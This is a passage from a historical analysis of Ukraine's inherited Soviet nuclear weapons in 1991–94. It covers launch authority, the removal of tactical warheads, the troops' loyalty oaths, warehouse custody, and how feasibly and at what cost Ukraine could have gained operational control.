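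No crisis ever tested the arrangement, and there is little evidence about it. The Ukrainian officials who spoke to Pifer's colleagues were bargaining over the weapons and had some reason to make their president's control sound firm. Budjeryn writes that Soviet command and control, and what became of it after 1991, is still not fully understood, and she could not get access to the Ukrainian defence ministry's documents. Her view on whether the veto would have worked is also unclear. She writes that there was "no reason to doubt" that Kravchuk's involvement was "insufficient to prevent a launch", where she seems to mean "sufficient". She attributes this view to Pifer, who reported only that the Ukrainians seemed confident.

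### Three possible launch orders

If Moscow had ordered a launch from Pervomaysk in the summer of 1992 and Kyiv had agreed, Yeltsin would have called Kravchuk, and under the Minsk agreement he would also have needed the consent of Belarus and Kazakhstan. He and Shaposhnikov would then have authorised the launch, and the General Staff would have sent the order with the unlocking codes. At Vinnytsia, Mikhtyuk would have waited for Kravchuk's code before passing the order to the division, which would have fired the missile. Ukraine's role would have added a telephone call and a code to a procedure that might have had to finish within half an hour.

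If Kyiv had refused consent, a launch would have broken the Minsk agreement, but the Russian equipment would not have stopped Moscow from authorising it and sending the codes. Mikhtyuk could have refused to pass the codes on, and the officers below him could have refused to act on them. Moscow would then have needed to find an officer in Ukraine willing to obey or, if it was possible, launch the missiles by remote command. Ukraine's last resort against a remote launch was to obstruct the silos, which would have required time and advance warning.

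If Yeltsin had used his reported emergency decree, or had not telephoned, Kravchuk would have known about the order only if somebody at Vinnytsia told him. He therefore relied on Mikhtyuk to warn him of an order as well as to block it, and without a warning he could not have sent trucks to block the silos. Moscow also had less need to override him than this case implies, because most of its strategic weapons were in Russia or on Russian submarines, where Kravchuk had no general or password.

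An order from Kyiv alone could not have launched the missiles. Kravchuk could have given Mikhtyuk his code, and Mikhtyuk could have told the crews to fire, but neither had the preliminary command or the unlocking codes that the missiles needed. Any attempt would also have alerted Moscow. Kravchuk's code could only release an order that somebody else had already given. The Almaty and Minsk agreements gave him no further power, since under both only the Russian president could decide on nuclear use.

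### The end of the joint command

The joint command lasted about a year and a half. By 1993 Russia had its own defence ministry and armed forces and no longer needed the Commonwealth to hold its nuclear weapons. Its partners in the Commonwealth had approved draft agreements that would have left the right to control the weapons with the joint command. Pavel Grachev, the Russian defence minister, objected that neither the command nor the Commonwealth was a state, and therefore they "cannot have the right to control and use nuclear weapons". He could cite the Almaty Declaration, in which the members had agreed that the Commonwealth was "neither a State nor a supra-State entity".

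Budjeryn dates the end of the Commonwealth's strategic forces to May 1993, when the Russian defence ministry and General Staff formally took over the control they had exercised all along. De Andreis and Calogero date the abolition of the joint military command as a whole to 15 June 1993.

Russia then restored the Soviet arrangement. It abolished the combined command of missiles, submarines and bombers and revived the separate command of the Strategic Rocket Forces. The Russian president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff each held a briefcase, as their Soviet counterparts had, and the Commonwealth's commanders no longer had any. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were no closer to having codes than in December 1991.

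Kravchuk's arrangement with Mikhtyuk did not depend on a joint command. Pifer joined the negotiations in 1993, so Ukrainian officials probably still told the Americans about their president's affirmative order after the Commonwealth's command had ended.

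## Withdrawal of the tactical weapons and Ukraine's administrative control

The oral code that Kravchuk shared with General Mikhtyuk applied to missiles in their silos. Kravchuk had no such code for the tactical weapons, which the military was already moving to Russia. The last of them left in the spring of 1992, and he learned this from journalists. This helped persuade Kyiv that it needed its own people around the remaining strategic weapons.

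### How the tactical weapons left

The withdrawals began before Ukraine became independent. General Viktor Esin, a senior staff officer of the Soviet missile forces, told Budjeryn that in the late 1980s the military had secretly started moving tactical weapons from Eastern Europe, the Baltic republics, Central Asia and the Caucasus to central depots in Russia. Esin did not list Ukraine, so most of the weapons there were probably still in place when the Soviet Union began to break up.

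On 27 September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its deployed tactical weapons and destroy many of them, and Gorbachev promised similar measures on 5 October. Budjeryn observes that these pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, gave the Soviet military political support for removing weapons even if the republics objected. Yeltsin renewed Gorbachev's pledges in January 1992 without consulting Kyiv. In *The Disintegration of the USSR*, Polina Sinovets, editor of a history of Ukraine's nuclear policy, cites CIA reports that Kravchuk was indignant.

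Kravchuk had agreed at Almaty that the tactical weapons would be removed by 1 July 1992. The agreement also promised "joint supervision" of their dismantlement, but his government supervised very little. Oleksandr Skipalskiy, who ran Ukraine's military intelligence in the 1990s, told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that Russian crews worked around the clock. He said officers in Ukraine cooperated because some of them were still in a chain of command that led to Moscow, and they sent a shipment when a superior told them that their leadership had approved it. He also recalled local officials in the Ivano-Frankivsk region, which had a large storage base, calling the removal a mistake, and a similar confrontation at Sambir in western Ukraine.

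In late February Kravchuk suspended the transfers. He announced this on 12 March, when more than half of the weapons had already left Ukraine, and explained that Ukraine had no guarantee Russia was destroying them.

His other motives are disputed. Budjeryn connects the suspension with the quarrel over Crimea and the former Soviet Black Sea Fleet based there, and thinks he was using the weapons as leverage. American officials thought so too. Sinovets believes he was also interested in a Ukrainian nuclear deterrent, citing her 2016 interview with him. She points out that he asked the United States to pay for a dismantlement plant in Ukraine, which might have been used to rebuild warheads in an emergency. But the request is weak evidence that he wanted to keep the weapons, because a plant in Ukraine would also have met his complaint that he could not see what Russia did with them.

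Some of the president's officials certainly opposed the transfer. Skipalskiy's service had prepared a report arguing against it, and he remembers seeing the head of the Ukrainian security service put the report in a folder to take to the president. The transfer was paused after that.

According to a US Defense Intelligence Agency report of March 1992, which Sinovets quotes, Russian officials responded by warning that the weapons still in Ukraine "may be destroyed at their current locations". Neither Sinovets nor Budjeryn describes any preparations to do this. Moscow would have needed custodians at the depots who still obeyed it to carry out the threat. It had reason to want the weapons back quickly, since it may not have known whether all of them had locks.

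On 9 April the Rada supported the suspension and called for international oversight of the dismantlement. It also, for the first time, made security guarantees a condition of disarmament. The next day Kravchuk and Yeltsin agreed on a procedure for verifying that Russia dismantled the warheads. According to Budjeryn, the transfers resumed with that agreement.

By her dates, the suspension lasted about six weeks, but Skipalskiy remembers it lasting two. He may have misremembered, or the weapons may have started moving again before the presidents agreed. Sinovets, summarising Budjeryn's book, writes that the Ukrainian defence ministry was under heavy Russian influence and was able to resume the transfers without the civilian leaders' consent.

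On 6 May Russia announced that the last tactical weapon had left Ukraine, almost two months early. Kravchuk, who was on an official visit to Washington, had not been told. The Ukrainian government was also disappointed with the verification. Skipalskiy says that the Russians showed Ukrainian observers a building, told them it was the processing facility, and let nobody in.

Kravchuk's suspension had some effect, since Yeltsin would otherwise have had little reason to negotiate a verification procedure. But it gave Kyiv no lasting control over the shipments, and payment for the warheads had to wait for later negotiations.

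### Two air bases in February 1992

Two weeks before Kravchuk stopped the transfers, airmen at two bases had to decide which government they served. The better documented case is Uzin, in the Kyiv region, which had 21 Tu-95MS bombers, 168 nuclear weapons for them, and a regiment of refuelling aircraft. The details come mainly from Russian and Ukrainian newspaper articles translated by the US government's Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS, 1992).

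The division at Uzin belonged to the Commonwealth's strategic forces. In January its superiors in long-range aviation ordered it to send six transport and tanker aircraft to Engels in Russia, and in early February they ordered it to send 18 motor vehicles to Tver. Many of the airmen suspected that this was the first step in moving the whole division. Lieutenant General Boris Konstantinov, who commanded the air army above it, denied this and said that the tankers were going to train with a Russian bomber regiment. He added that he had the right to move the aircraft without giving his subordinates a reason.

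Ukraine's president had forbidden anyone to take military equipment out of the country, and its defence minister had declared orders from the former Soviet ministry illegal. A prosecutor visited the division's commander, Major General Mikhail Bashkirov, and warned him that he would be criminally liable if he let equipment leave. Keeping it in Ukraine would mean disobeying his military superiors. On 10 February air traffic controllers stopped aircraft from leaving Ukraine while a fighter and an air defence unit were on alert.

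Three days later the tanker regiment decided to swear loyalty to Ukraine, and Bashkirov and his staff joined it. Mary Mycio, who drove to Uzin that month with other Western journalists, recalls that the tanker pilots had refused an order to fly to Russia without Kyiv's knowledge. One very young recruit was guarding the gate of the nuclear bomber base, where the journalists had expected watchtowers and dogs, and he let them in.

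A Ukrainian army newspaper reported that 67 per cent of the division's personnel took the oath, while a Moscow newspaper reported that most of the bomber regiment's pilots and navigators refused it. Both reports can be true, since the division also included the tanker regiment and ground staff. If so, Ukraine had won over most of the base but not most of the men who flew the bombers. According to officers in Ukraine, the defence ministry in Kyiv sent troops from nearby Bila Tserkva to block the runway if anyone tried to take off. Colonel General Igor Kalugin, the head of long-range aviation, confirmed that the troops' vehicles had lined the runway.

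On the same day, 13 February, six Su-24M bombers flew to Russia from Starokostiantyniv, another base in Ukraine. Kyiv called this a hijacking and demanded the return of the aircraft and their crews, whom it wanted to put on trial. Marshal Shaposhnikov refused. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Defections' to Russia Raise Ukrainian Ire*, published a week later, mistakenly describes Bashkirov as the commander of the unit that lost the six aircraft. He commanded the heavy bombers at Uzin, where airmen, unlike the crews at Starokostiantyniv, refused to let aircraft go to Russia.

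In one aircrew at Uzin, three officers took the Ukrainian oath and the fourth refused. For many officers, the choice was partly about where they could live. Two captains who had not sworn the oath said they did not condemn those who had, because those men had waited half their lives for their flats in Uzin.

The Commonwealth's command dismissed Bashkirov and sent his file to the Ukrainian defence ministry, although Kravchuk had promised to protect those who took the oath. Ukraine could not restore him to his command, but by mid-March it had made him an assistant to the defence minister, according to a newspaper report listed in JPRS's *Military Affairs* (1992).

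In the settlement, the Commonwealth's air commanders agreed not to remove more equipment from Ukraine without the Ukrainian ministry's approval, and both sides promised not to punish anyone for taking or refusing the oath. Kravchuk wrote to the airmen that Ukrainian law protected them and that they would continue to carry out the Commonwealth's strategic missions. The division was to keep its existing place in the chain of command until the end of 1994. Kyiv took responsibility for the personnel and gained a say over where the aircraft went, but left their military tasks to the Commonwealth. Two months later, Kravchuk applied much the same arrangement to all the strategic forces in Ukraine.

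### The April decree

By then Kyiv had several reasons to distrust the joint command. The defence minister, Kostyantyn Morozov, told the Rada in April that the command's obstruction was making a Ukrainian army much harder to build than expected. The two sides also disagreed about what "strategic" meant. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Ukraine used the word only for units with nuclear weapons, while the Soviet General Staff had used it for any air, naval or army unit that defended the whole former Soviet territory. Under the wider definition, Moscow could claim much of the army that Ukraine was trying to create.

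On 2 April Kravchuk met his defence council, senior officials and nuclear specialists for the first high-level expert discussion of Ukraine's nuclear policy. Yuri Kostenko, the environment minister, recalled that they talked about how to disarm safely and in Ukraine's interest, not about how to gain operational control. Ukraine had promised at Minsk to dismantle the strategic missiles by the end of 1994, but the experts thought it could not do so safely by then. Yakov Aizenberg, whose company designed missile guidance systems, told them that the "blocking button" Kravchuk wanted could not be added without Russia's consent.

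Kravchuk's decree followed on 5 April and ordered the defence ministry to take "direct" control of all armed forces in Ukraine and "administrative" control of the strategic ones. The ministry set up a Center for Administrative Control of the Strategic Nuclear Forces, which was to oversee everything the strategic units did apart from command and control. Budjeryn writes that the Center was "ostensibly" responsible for all this. The qualifier is justified because Ukraine acquired the different parts of administrative control at different speeds.

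Pay and supply gave Kyiv influence over the troops' daily lives. At Uzin the bombers stood idle for nearly a month in early 1992 because the base had no fuel, and three aircraft flew to Russia to train at an airfield that had some. More than 80 officers in a missile formation in the Khmelnytskyi region had no housing and worried that they would lose their jobs when the warheads left. In February 1992 Major General Zhivitsa, the acting chief of Ukraine's Main Staff, assured them in the Ukrainian army newspaper that the law forbade discharging anyone without a pension and a home, according to a translation in JPRS. Officers who believed him had a practical reason to prefer Ukrainian administration, though it is less certain that the state could afford the pensions and housing.

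Kyiv's control over appointments was weaker at first, as Bashkirov's dismissal had shown. After the decree, Kyiv could claim the right to choose commanders, but it largely kept those it had inherited. General Mykola Filatov, for example, commanded the missile division at Pervomaysk from 1990 to 1994. This continuity probably helped keep the missiles safe, but it also left Ukraine dependent on men who had made their careers in a Soviet service and had personal ties to officers in Russia.

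### When the troops swore loyalty to Ukraine

An officer's oath was the clearest public sign of which government he would obey, but the sources disagree about when the missile troops took it. In her 2022 article, Budjeryn describes a gradual change. The bomber forces at Uzin and Pryluky had taken the Ukrainian oath by mid-1992, as had many missile units at Pervomaysk and in the Khmelnytskyi region. The guards at the central storage sites had taken it by mid-1993. The most senior missile officers kept their Soviet oath longest, until early 1994.

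In the autumn of 1993, Ukrainian officials told the Americans that all military personnel in Ukraine, except those in the Black Sea Fleet, had sworn loyalty to Ukraine in 1992. Pifer notes that Budjeryn's book dates the senior missile commanders' oath to February 1994, and writes that he is not sure what to make of the difference.

The later date is more likely for the commanders. Budjeryn's sources included Filatov, a senior missile officer who would have remembered when he took the oath. The officials speaking to the Americans were negotiating over the weapons and had an interest in presenting the forces as fully Ukrainian. They may also have been describing the rank and file and leaving out a few generals.

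If the later date is right, Mikhtyuk was probably still under the Soviet oath when he agreed to hold back a launch order until he heard Kravchuk's code. That oath was to a state that no longer existed, and it obliged him to obey neither Russia nor Ukraine.

### Who held the stored warheads

Ukraine also had strategic warheads in storage, including spare missile warheads and those removed from the bombers' cruise missiles. Some were in depots at the bases, and the rest were at central storage sites, which the Soviet military called "Object S". The defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate had run these sites from Moscow, and for years historians and diplomats disagreed about whether its Russian successor still ran them after 1991.

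Budjeryn's book *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) stated that Ukraine had custody of the depots at the bases while Moscow kept the central sites at Makariv, Tsybulevo and Nadvirna. The US State Department had at first believed the same about the storage sites. But in autumn 1993, Ukrainian officials told American diplomats that only Ukrainian personnel ran them. Retired senior Russian officers confirmed this when Pifer asked them in 2008 and again in 2019. They said they had trusted the Ukrainians to look after the warheads responsibly, largely because the officers on both sides had served together in the Soviet missile forces.

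In her reply to Pifer and colleagues, Budjeryn accepted the correction. She had since read Filatov's memoir, *The Lost Missile-Nuclear Shield of Ukraine* (2020), in which he writes that the operational Object S sites were part of the Ukrainian armed forces from 1992. Two of them first came under the 43rd Missile Army, then under the new Center for a time, before returning to the army's direct command.

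There is strong evidence that Ukraine had custody, at least by late 1993. Filatov and the Ukrainian officials might have wanted to exaggerate their country's control, but the retired Russian officers had no obvious reason to. Budjeryn's own 2022 article also supports this, since it places guards who had taken the Ukrainian oath at the central sites by mid-1993.

The number of central sites and the exact date each one changed hands are still unclear. Budjeryn's book and her 2025 reply name three sites, while her 2022 article counts four. Filatov mentions two that came under the missile army, but he describes only "operational" sites, so others may already have closed because Ukraine needed less storage once the tactical weapons were gone. Alternatively, two sites may have changed hands first and the others later, in which case Russia kept some of the stored warheads for part of 1992 or even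 into 1993. The guards' oath does not settle this, because "by mid-1993" is only the latest date by which they had sworn it.

Budjeryn thinks the correction supports her book's argument that Ukraine had more power to decide nuclear questions than most accounts recognise. But she doubts that custody changed the strategic, political and economic reasons Ukraine's leaders had for giving up the weapons.

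### Delay without independence

Ukraine's position in 1993 was much stronger than it had been in the spring of 1992. Moscow had removed the tactical weapons by ordering officers who still obeyed it to do so. To remove the strategic warheads in the same way, it would have needed the cooperation of guards and missile crews who were under Ukrainian administration and had mostly sworn loyalty to Ukraine. Pifer writes that after the tactical withdrawal Kyiv made clear that it would have a say in what happened to the strategic warheads, missiles and bombers. Ukraine could refuse to hand over warheads, keep Russian or American specialists out of the sites, and delay removal until it had negotiated terms. The last strategic warheads left in June 1996, more than four years after the last tactical ones.

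This power had limits even as a means of obstruction. Retired Russian officers told Pifer that they trusted the Ukrainian custodians, having served with them, and those friendships might have helped Moscow if it had asked for something Kyiv opposed. Events in early 1992 suggest that some officers would have followed their old commanders and others the new government. No serious confrontation over the strategic warheads took place, so nobody knows how the officers would have divided in one.

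Ukraine had administrative control of the weapons it held but could not launch them, because the codes stayed in Moscow. It could house and pay the warhead specialists, but it still needed Russia to service the warheads. Kravchuk told Budjeryn in a 2017 interview that he had worried about their safety, which Ukraine could not ensure without Russian help.

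## Whether Ukraine could have gained launch authority

Ukraine never had operational control of the strategic weapons it guarded, as NTI's *Ukraine* notes. Most specialists who studied the question in the 1990s thought Ukraine could have acquired that control, but they doubted that an independent nuclear force would have lasted.

Launch authority requires international recognition as well as launch codes. Ukraine could have passed a law giving its president the right to order a launch, but the United States and Russia had both ruled out a second nuclear successor to the Soviet Union. Engineers could have provided only the technical ability to launch missiles on Ukraine's orders. To gain that ability, Ukraine would have had to bypass the locks, set new targets and build its own communications. It would then have had to maintain the warheads and eventually replace them.

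### The locks

Gennadi Pavlov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences made the firmest claim that the locks would hold, in evidence to a US Senate committee in September 1991. He was evidently the former missile officer who prepared joint testimony on the coup with Blair. According to Hands (1993), in *A Black Sea spat with doomsday in waiting*, Pavlov said that the political leaders and the high command each had to generate electronic codes, and that no missile could fire without them.

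Hands, a novelist researching a book, talked to Russian intelligence officers and to a Ukrainian major who commanded a launch crew, and concluded that the locks were older and less reliable than Pavlov had implied. He does not name any of his informants, so his account is weak evidence by itself.

In the summer of 1993, Blair wrote in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* that Ukraine might quickly get round the Russian locks if it seized the missiles intact. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017), the fullest study of Ukraine's technical capacity, quotes his later description of the locks on the bombers' cruise missiles as "just gimmicks designed to buy time". Ukraine also had a firm that knew the equipment, Monolit in Kharkiv, which had made command hardware for Soviet missiles, including devices that blocked unauthorised access.

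Yakov Aizenberg advised Kravchuk in April 1992 that nobody could add a blocking button without Russia's consent. This does not contradict Blair, because Aizenberg was discussing an addition to a system that Moscow still ran. Blair thought Ukraine's easiest course was to give its SS-24 missiles new guidance and locking equipment of its own, which would have taken them out of that system.

By 1993 senior Russian officers were no longer saying that the locks would hold. They told Time that Ukraine was trying to break the launch codes and would need six months to a year. This can be reconciled with Pavlov's earlier claim, because he had described what a crew could do with the system as it stood, while the officers were describing what specialists could do with months to work on it. Each claim also suited Moscow at the time. In 1991 the Soviet military wanted to reassure the West about its long-range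 missiles, and in 1993 Russia wanted the West to put pressure on Kyiv. Blair had less reason to slant his answer, and his view that the locks would delay skilled people rather than stop them is the most credible, although nobody is known to have tested it.

The bombers' weapons looked easier to take over. Blair put their number at about 670 and thought Ukraine might already have custody of them in practice. Yuri Dubinin, who led the Russian delegation in the 1993 talks, recalls in *Russia in Global Affairs* that General Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, considered Ukraine capable of using these weapons because the bomber crews and warhead specialists had taken the Ukrainian oath. Blair, however, reported a belief that the Russian-coded locks were still intact and that Russia had earlier removed guidance components from the cruise missiles. If so, Ukraine could not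 have armed the weapons or guided the missiles.

### Targets and communications

Soviet planners had aimed the missiles in Ukraine at the United States. Blair thought that once Ukraine overcame the locks, the only major hurdle remaining would be programming new targets.

Ukrainian industry had built one of the two types of intercontinental missile based in Ukraine and designed the guidance for the other. Pivdenmash, the rocket factory in Dnipropetrovsk, had built the 46 SS-24s, but their guidance systems came from Russia. The 130 SS-19s came from a Russian factory, but Khartron, the Kharkiv company that Aizenberg directed, had designed their guidance, according to *Denuclearization Again?*, a 2018 War on the Rocks article by Budjeryn and Sinovets. Khartron had also worked on guidance for a third missile, the SS-18, so it had relevant experience if Ukraine wanted to replace the SS-24's Russian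 guidance.

Distance was a less obvious problem, because intercontinental missiles have a minimum range. The politicians who wanted to keep some missiles wanted the SS-24s, but Sinovets and Budjeryn, relying on Blair, give the SS-24's minimum range as 2,700 kilometres, which put all of European Russia too close to hit. The Soviet military had tested the SS-19 at about 1,000 kilometres, roughly the distance to Moscow from the missile field at Khmelnytskyi, where 90 of them stood. But the SS-19 used a toxic and corrosive liquid fuel, its service life was due to end in 1998, and Ukraine began decommissioning the first SS-19 regiment in July 1993.

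Budjeryn put the point more strongly in an interview with Giacomo (2022), *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, saying that the missiles' ranges of 10,000 kilometres and more left only targets like Vladivostok. That is too sweeping, since her earlier figures put Moscow within range of the SS-19 and much of Siberia within range of the SS-24.

Accurate targeting also depends on precise measurements of the earth's surface, which the Soviet Union had collected by satellite. In a 1993 *Arms Control Today* article cited by Sinovets and Budjeryn, William Kincade wrote that Ukraine would need its own satellites for these measurements and for early warning of an attack. Pivdenmash built space rockets, but Ukraine had no launch site for them.

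Ukraine would have needed a central command post, senior to the Vinnytsia headquarters, that could send the missiles a valid order. Monolit's engineers could have tried to adapt the existing equipment, at least for the SS-24s. Kincade added that Ukraine would have to change how it deployed its forces so that some would survive a first strike. Russian officers knew the silos' exact locations, so a Ukrainian force that depended on them would have been easy to target.

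### Maintaining the warheads

Ukraine might have solved the problems of locks and targets, but it would still have depended on Russia for ongoing maintenance of the warheads. Dubinin writes that only specialists from the factory that made a warhead could service it adequately, and that emergency work had to be done at the factory. All these factories were in Russia. Kravchuk told a Canadian journalist in December 1992 that Ukraine could become "a hostage of its own missiles".

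By late 1993 some warheads had deteriorated, and each side blamed the other. The Russian officers who spoke to Time complained that Ukraine no longer let Russian engineers do routine maintenance on the missiles. The Ministry of Defense of Ukraine (1993) wrote to the country's chief nuclear negotiator, Borys Tarasyuk, on 4 November that some warheads had departed from their normal parameters. It attributed this mainly to Russia's "persistent unwillingness" to repair them and supply parts. Both complaints may have been justified, since the Russian one was about missiles and the Ukrainian one about warheads. The letter also confirms that Ukraine depended on Russia to maintain the warheads, because a ministry that could make the repairs itself would not have needed to complain.

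Russia depended on Ukraine too. Pivdenmash had built the SS-18, a heavy missile that carried ten warheads, and still serviced those deployed in Russia. At the defence council meeting of April 1992, Stanislav Konyukhov, chief designer at the neighbouring Pivdenne design bureau, proposed using this work as leverage. Ukraine would keep servicing the SS-18s, and in return Russia would look after the warheads in Ukraine.

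Kyiv tried to bargain with Russia over maintaining the weapons. In January 1993 Russian and Ukrainian experts quickly drafted an agreement under which each country's factories would service the missiles they had built. Dubinin complains that Ukraine then refused to sign it. Under a March instruction from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Ukraine (1993), Ukraine would sign only "in a package" with a matching agreement on the warheads. Russia had offered to service the warheads under a separate agreement, but Ukraine's own draft would have made Russia recognise Ukrainian ownership of them. By then the dispute was more about who owned the weapons than about servicing them.

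Konyukhov's leverage could help Ukraine get the weapons serviced while Moscow kept operational control of them, but it would have been much less useful if Ukraine had taken control. Dubinin told the Ukrainian delegation that the NPT barred Russia from helping a non-nuclear state obtain nuclear weapons, and Russia could have used the same argument to stop servicing the weapons in Ukraine. If Ukraine had retaliated by ending its support for the SS-18s, Russia would eventually have lost the use of one type of missile, while Ukraine would have had warheads that nobody in the country was qualified to maintain.

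### Replacing the warheads

Even well-maintained warheads would not have lasted long. Sinovets and Budjeryn cite a 1993 Foreign Ministry paper, according to which the warheads' service life would expire within five to ten years. To replace them, Ukraine would have needed facilities that the Soviet Union had built only in Russia.

Ukraine had some of the industry needed to make nuclear warheads. It mined uranium and processed the ore at Zhovti Vody, operated fifteen power reactors, and had well-regarded physics institutes in Kyiv and Kharkiv. According to unconfirmed reports, the Pivdenne design bureau had received the design of a Soviet warhead in late 1991, for a missile that Ukrainian and Russian engineers were developing together. But Ukraine could not enrich uranium to make it usable in a bomb or extract plutonium from used nuclear fuel, and it had no plant that made warheads.

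In February 1993, Foreign Minister Zlenko wrote to the Rada's leadership that Ukraine had about a third of the components of a nuclear missile complex (Zlenko 1993). He was a little too pessimistic, since he wrote that Ukraine could not make solid rocket fuel, which a plant in Pavlohrad produced. His ministry wanted the weapons gone, and he admitted that most of his figures were approximate.

Budjeryn and Sinovets's War on the Rocks article reports a more optimistic Ukrainian study, also from 1993, which concluded that the country could be enriching uranium in five to seven years. Even if work had begun at once, Ukraine would have had its first enriched uranium between 1998 and 2000, when some of the existing warheads might already have expired. It could have recycled the uranium and plutonium from the old warheads in the meantime, but it would still have needed a plant to make new warheads.

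### Estimates of time and cost

The best-known estimate is that Ukraine could have controlled the weapons within 12 to 18 months. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) repeats it and credits it only to "Western analysts". It may come from one of two 1993 studies, by Kincade and by Martin DeWing of the Monterey Institute, which Sinovets and Budjeryn cite for a range of 6 to 18 months. Other estimates run from a few months to many decades, mainly because they are estimates of different things.

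| Who made the estimate | What Ukraine would have achieved | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blair, summer 1993 | Missiles aimed at Moscow, if Russia did not interfere | Several months |
| Hands, June 1993 | The 46 SS-24s ready for use | By that autumn |
| Russian officers quoted by Time | Breaking the launch codes | Six months to a year |
| DeWing and Kincade, 1993 | Control over launches | 6 to 18 months |
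| Ukrainian scientists, 1993 | Uranium enrichment | Five to seven years |
| National Space Agency of Ukraine, mid-1993 | SS-24 guidance and control, an enrichment plant and a warhead plant | $3 billion |
| American experts quoted by Zlenko, February 1993 | A store for weapons material, and reprocessing of material from warheads | $1 billion, plus $400–500 million a year |
| Viktor Mikhailov, Russian atomic energy minister, 1994 | Becoming a nuclear power | "Many decades" |
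| Leonid Kuchma, president of Ukraine, November 1994 | A complete production cycle for warheads | $160–200 billion within ten years |

The two highest estimates came from men arguing against a Ukrainian bomb. Kuchma gave his while persuading the Rada to join the NPT, although as prime minister in 1993 he had favoured keeping the SS-24s for a time. Mikhailov valued Russia's whole nuclear complex at about five billion dollars, which makes Kuchma's figure look inflated. The space agency's estimate of three billion may be too low. It comes from a 2017 interview with Andrew Zhalko-Tytarenko, the agency's deputy director at the time, whose industry stood to gain from the work. But even three billion dollars was a large sum for a country with hyperinflation. Volodymyr Horbulin, later Kuchma's national security adviser, recalled that the main obstacle to any nuclear option was the lack of money and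 time (Budjeryn).

The shortest estimates do not account for how other countries would have responded. Blair's estimate of "several months" assumes that Ukraine could work "with impunity", but he thought Russia might resist with force. Zlenko warned the Rada of sanctions, a blockade and possibly an attack on Ukrainian facilities like the one on Iraq's. Russia also supplied the fuel for the power reactors that produced some 30 per cent of Ukraine's energy, so it could have done serious damage within those months without using force.

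### General Tolubko's proposal

The most prominent advocate of keeping a nuclear deterrent was Major General Volodymyr Tolubko, a member of the Rada who had commanded the missile division at Pervomaysk. In April 1992 he told the Rada that its promise to become a non-nuclear state had been "romantic and premature", and that the 46 SS-24s were enough to "deter any aggressor". In articles later that year he argued that nuclear weapons would cost less than modernising a large conventional army.

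Tolubko sent his plan to Ukraine's leaders on 1 July 1993. *Nuclear Weapons, Space Fleet* (Tolubko 1993) offered two options: Ukraine could build its own nuclear weapons industry, or it could operate the weapons jointly with Russia. He conceded that Ukraine had neither the money nor the time for the first. He therefore argued that Ukraine should declare itself a nuclear state and keep the SS-24s in close cooperation with Moscow. He evidently saw the United States as the enemy, since he wrote that joint operation would spare Ukraine the fate of "Grenada, Yugoslavia, and Iraq".

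The first deputy foreign minister sent the ministry's reply on 27 July (Makarevych 1993). Its central point, quoted by Budjeryn, was that Moscow would agree to joint operation only "on condition of a close political and military union", which most Ukrainian leaders were trying to avoid. The ministry also criticised Tolubko for ignoring the isolation and sanctions that would follow.

Tolubko knew the missiles better than almost anyone in Ukrainian politics and badly wanted to keep them, so his admission that Ukraine could not maintain them alone is more credible than the same claim from a diplomat. The admission also undermined his plan, because Russian help would have kept the SS-24s in working order but left Russia with leverage over them, and they could hardly have protected Ukraine against Russia.

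Some officers on both sides liked the idea of sharing control of the weapons. General Anatoliy Lopata, then chief of the Ukrainian General Staff, recalled that as late as 1994 a Russian deputy defence minister, Boris Gromov, offered to leave the strategic forces in Ukraine. Russia would have kept operational control, and Ukraine would have had administrative control and some means of blocking a launch. Lopata claims that the two defence establishments signed preliminary documents before Ukraine's Foreign Ministry stopped the plan.

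### Whether Kyiv tried to take control

Russian officials repeatedly said that Ukraine was trying to take control. In November 1992, according to Hands, Russian military sources told *The New York Times* that a secret institute in Kharkiv was working on ways to bypass the locks. Sinovets and Budjeryn mention reports, which they could not corroborate, that the Russian military and the CIA detected Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the command system in early and mid-1993. Sinovets and Budjeryn also could not rule out that Russia was spreading alarm to make Ukraine disarm.

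Moscow's public warnings grew sharper that summer. Dubinin writes that on 3 July the Ukrainian defence ministry placed the nuclear arsenals under the 43rd Missile Army and ordered the specialists who serviced them to take the Ukrainian oath. Kolesnikov accused Ukraine of "crawling toward nuclear status". On 5 August the Russian government said that Kyiv's actions were leading to "very serious consequences for international stability and security" and setting a dangerous precedent. The lines Dubinin quotes contain no threat to use force.

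The Ukrainians who would have been involved deny any such attempt. Lopata told Sinovets that nobody ever asked the General Staff to prepare options for taking operational control. Kravchuk and Yuri Kostenko, who disagreed about almost everything else in nuclear policy, both said that the government never seriously considered taking control. Kostenko told UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, that the bid for control was a myth, and that neither the parliament nor the government had decided on one. These are later recollections by men with reputations to protect. But Kostenko thought Ukraine had given up the weapons for too little in return, so he had little reason to hide an attempt to keep them.

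The space agency's study shows that one part of the government examined the question in mid-1993, including the option of a Ukrainian guidance and control system for the SS-24s. Sinovets and Budjeryn found no sign that Kyiv went beyond such studies and discussions. Kyiv was also dismantling the SS-19s, the only missiles that could have hit Moscow, which suggests that it was not preparing to threaten the city.

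The Russian reports may still have had some basis. In April 1992 the Rada had ordered the development of "technical means" to prevent a launch from Ukrainian soil, and Kravchuk had asked specialists for a blocking button. Kharkiv, where Khartron and Monolit were based, was the natural place for that work. A Russian officer who learned that Ukrainian engineers were studying the command system could not easily have told whether they were trying to block launches or gain the ability to order them.

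## Succession, ownership and the Lisbon Protocol

Kravchuk and Kostenko both denied that Ukraine had tried to take operational control of the missiles, but maintained that Ukraine owned them. They based this claim on state succession, the rules by which a new state takes over the treaties and property of one that has ceased to exist. If Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were successors to the Soviet Union, they had a claim to its nuclear weapons, although the purpose of the NPT was to prevent new nuclear states. But if they were not successors, they had no duties under START, even though 361 of the missiles it limited were on their territory.

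In October 1990 a US Defense Department lawyer considered how a Soviet break-up would affect START. According to Budjeryn, he concluded that the effect on verification would be a principal concern, whatever rules of succession applied.

Nobody disputed that the republics had inherited the Soviet conventional weapons on their soil, such as tanks and aircraft. Reginald Bartholomew, the State Department official who toured the four capitals in January 1992, urged their governments to treat the agreement on conventional forces in Europe as multilateral and divide the weapons it covered among the new states, but he wanted START to stay a treaty between two countries.

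### One nuclear heir

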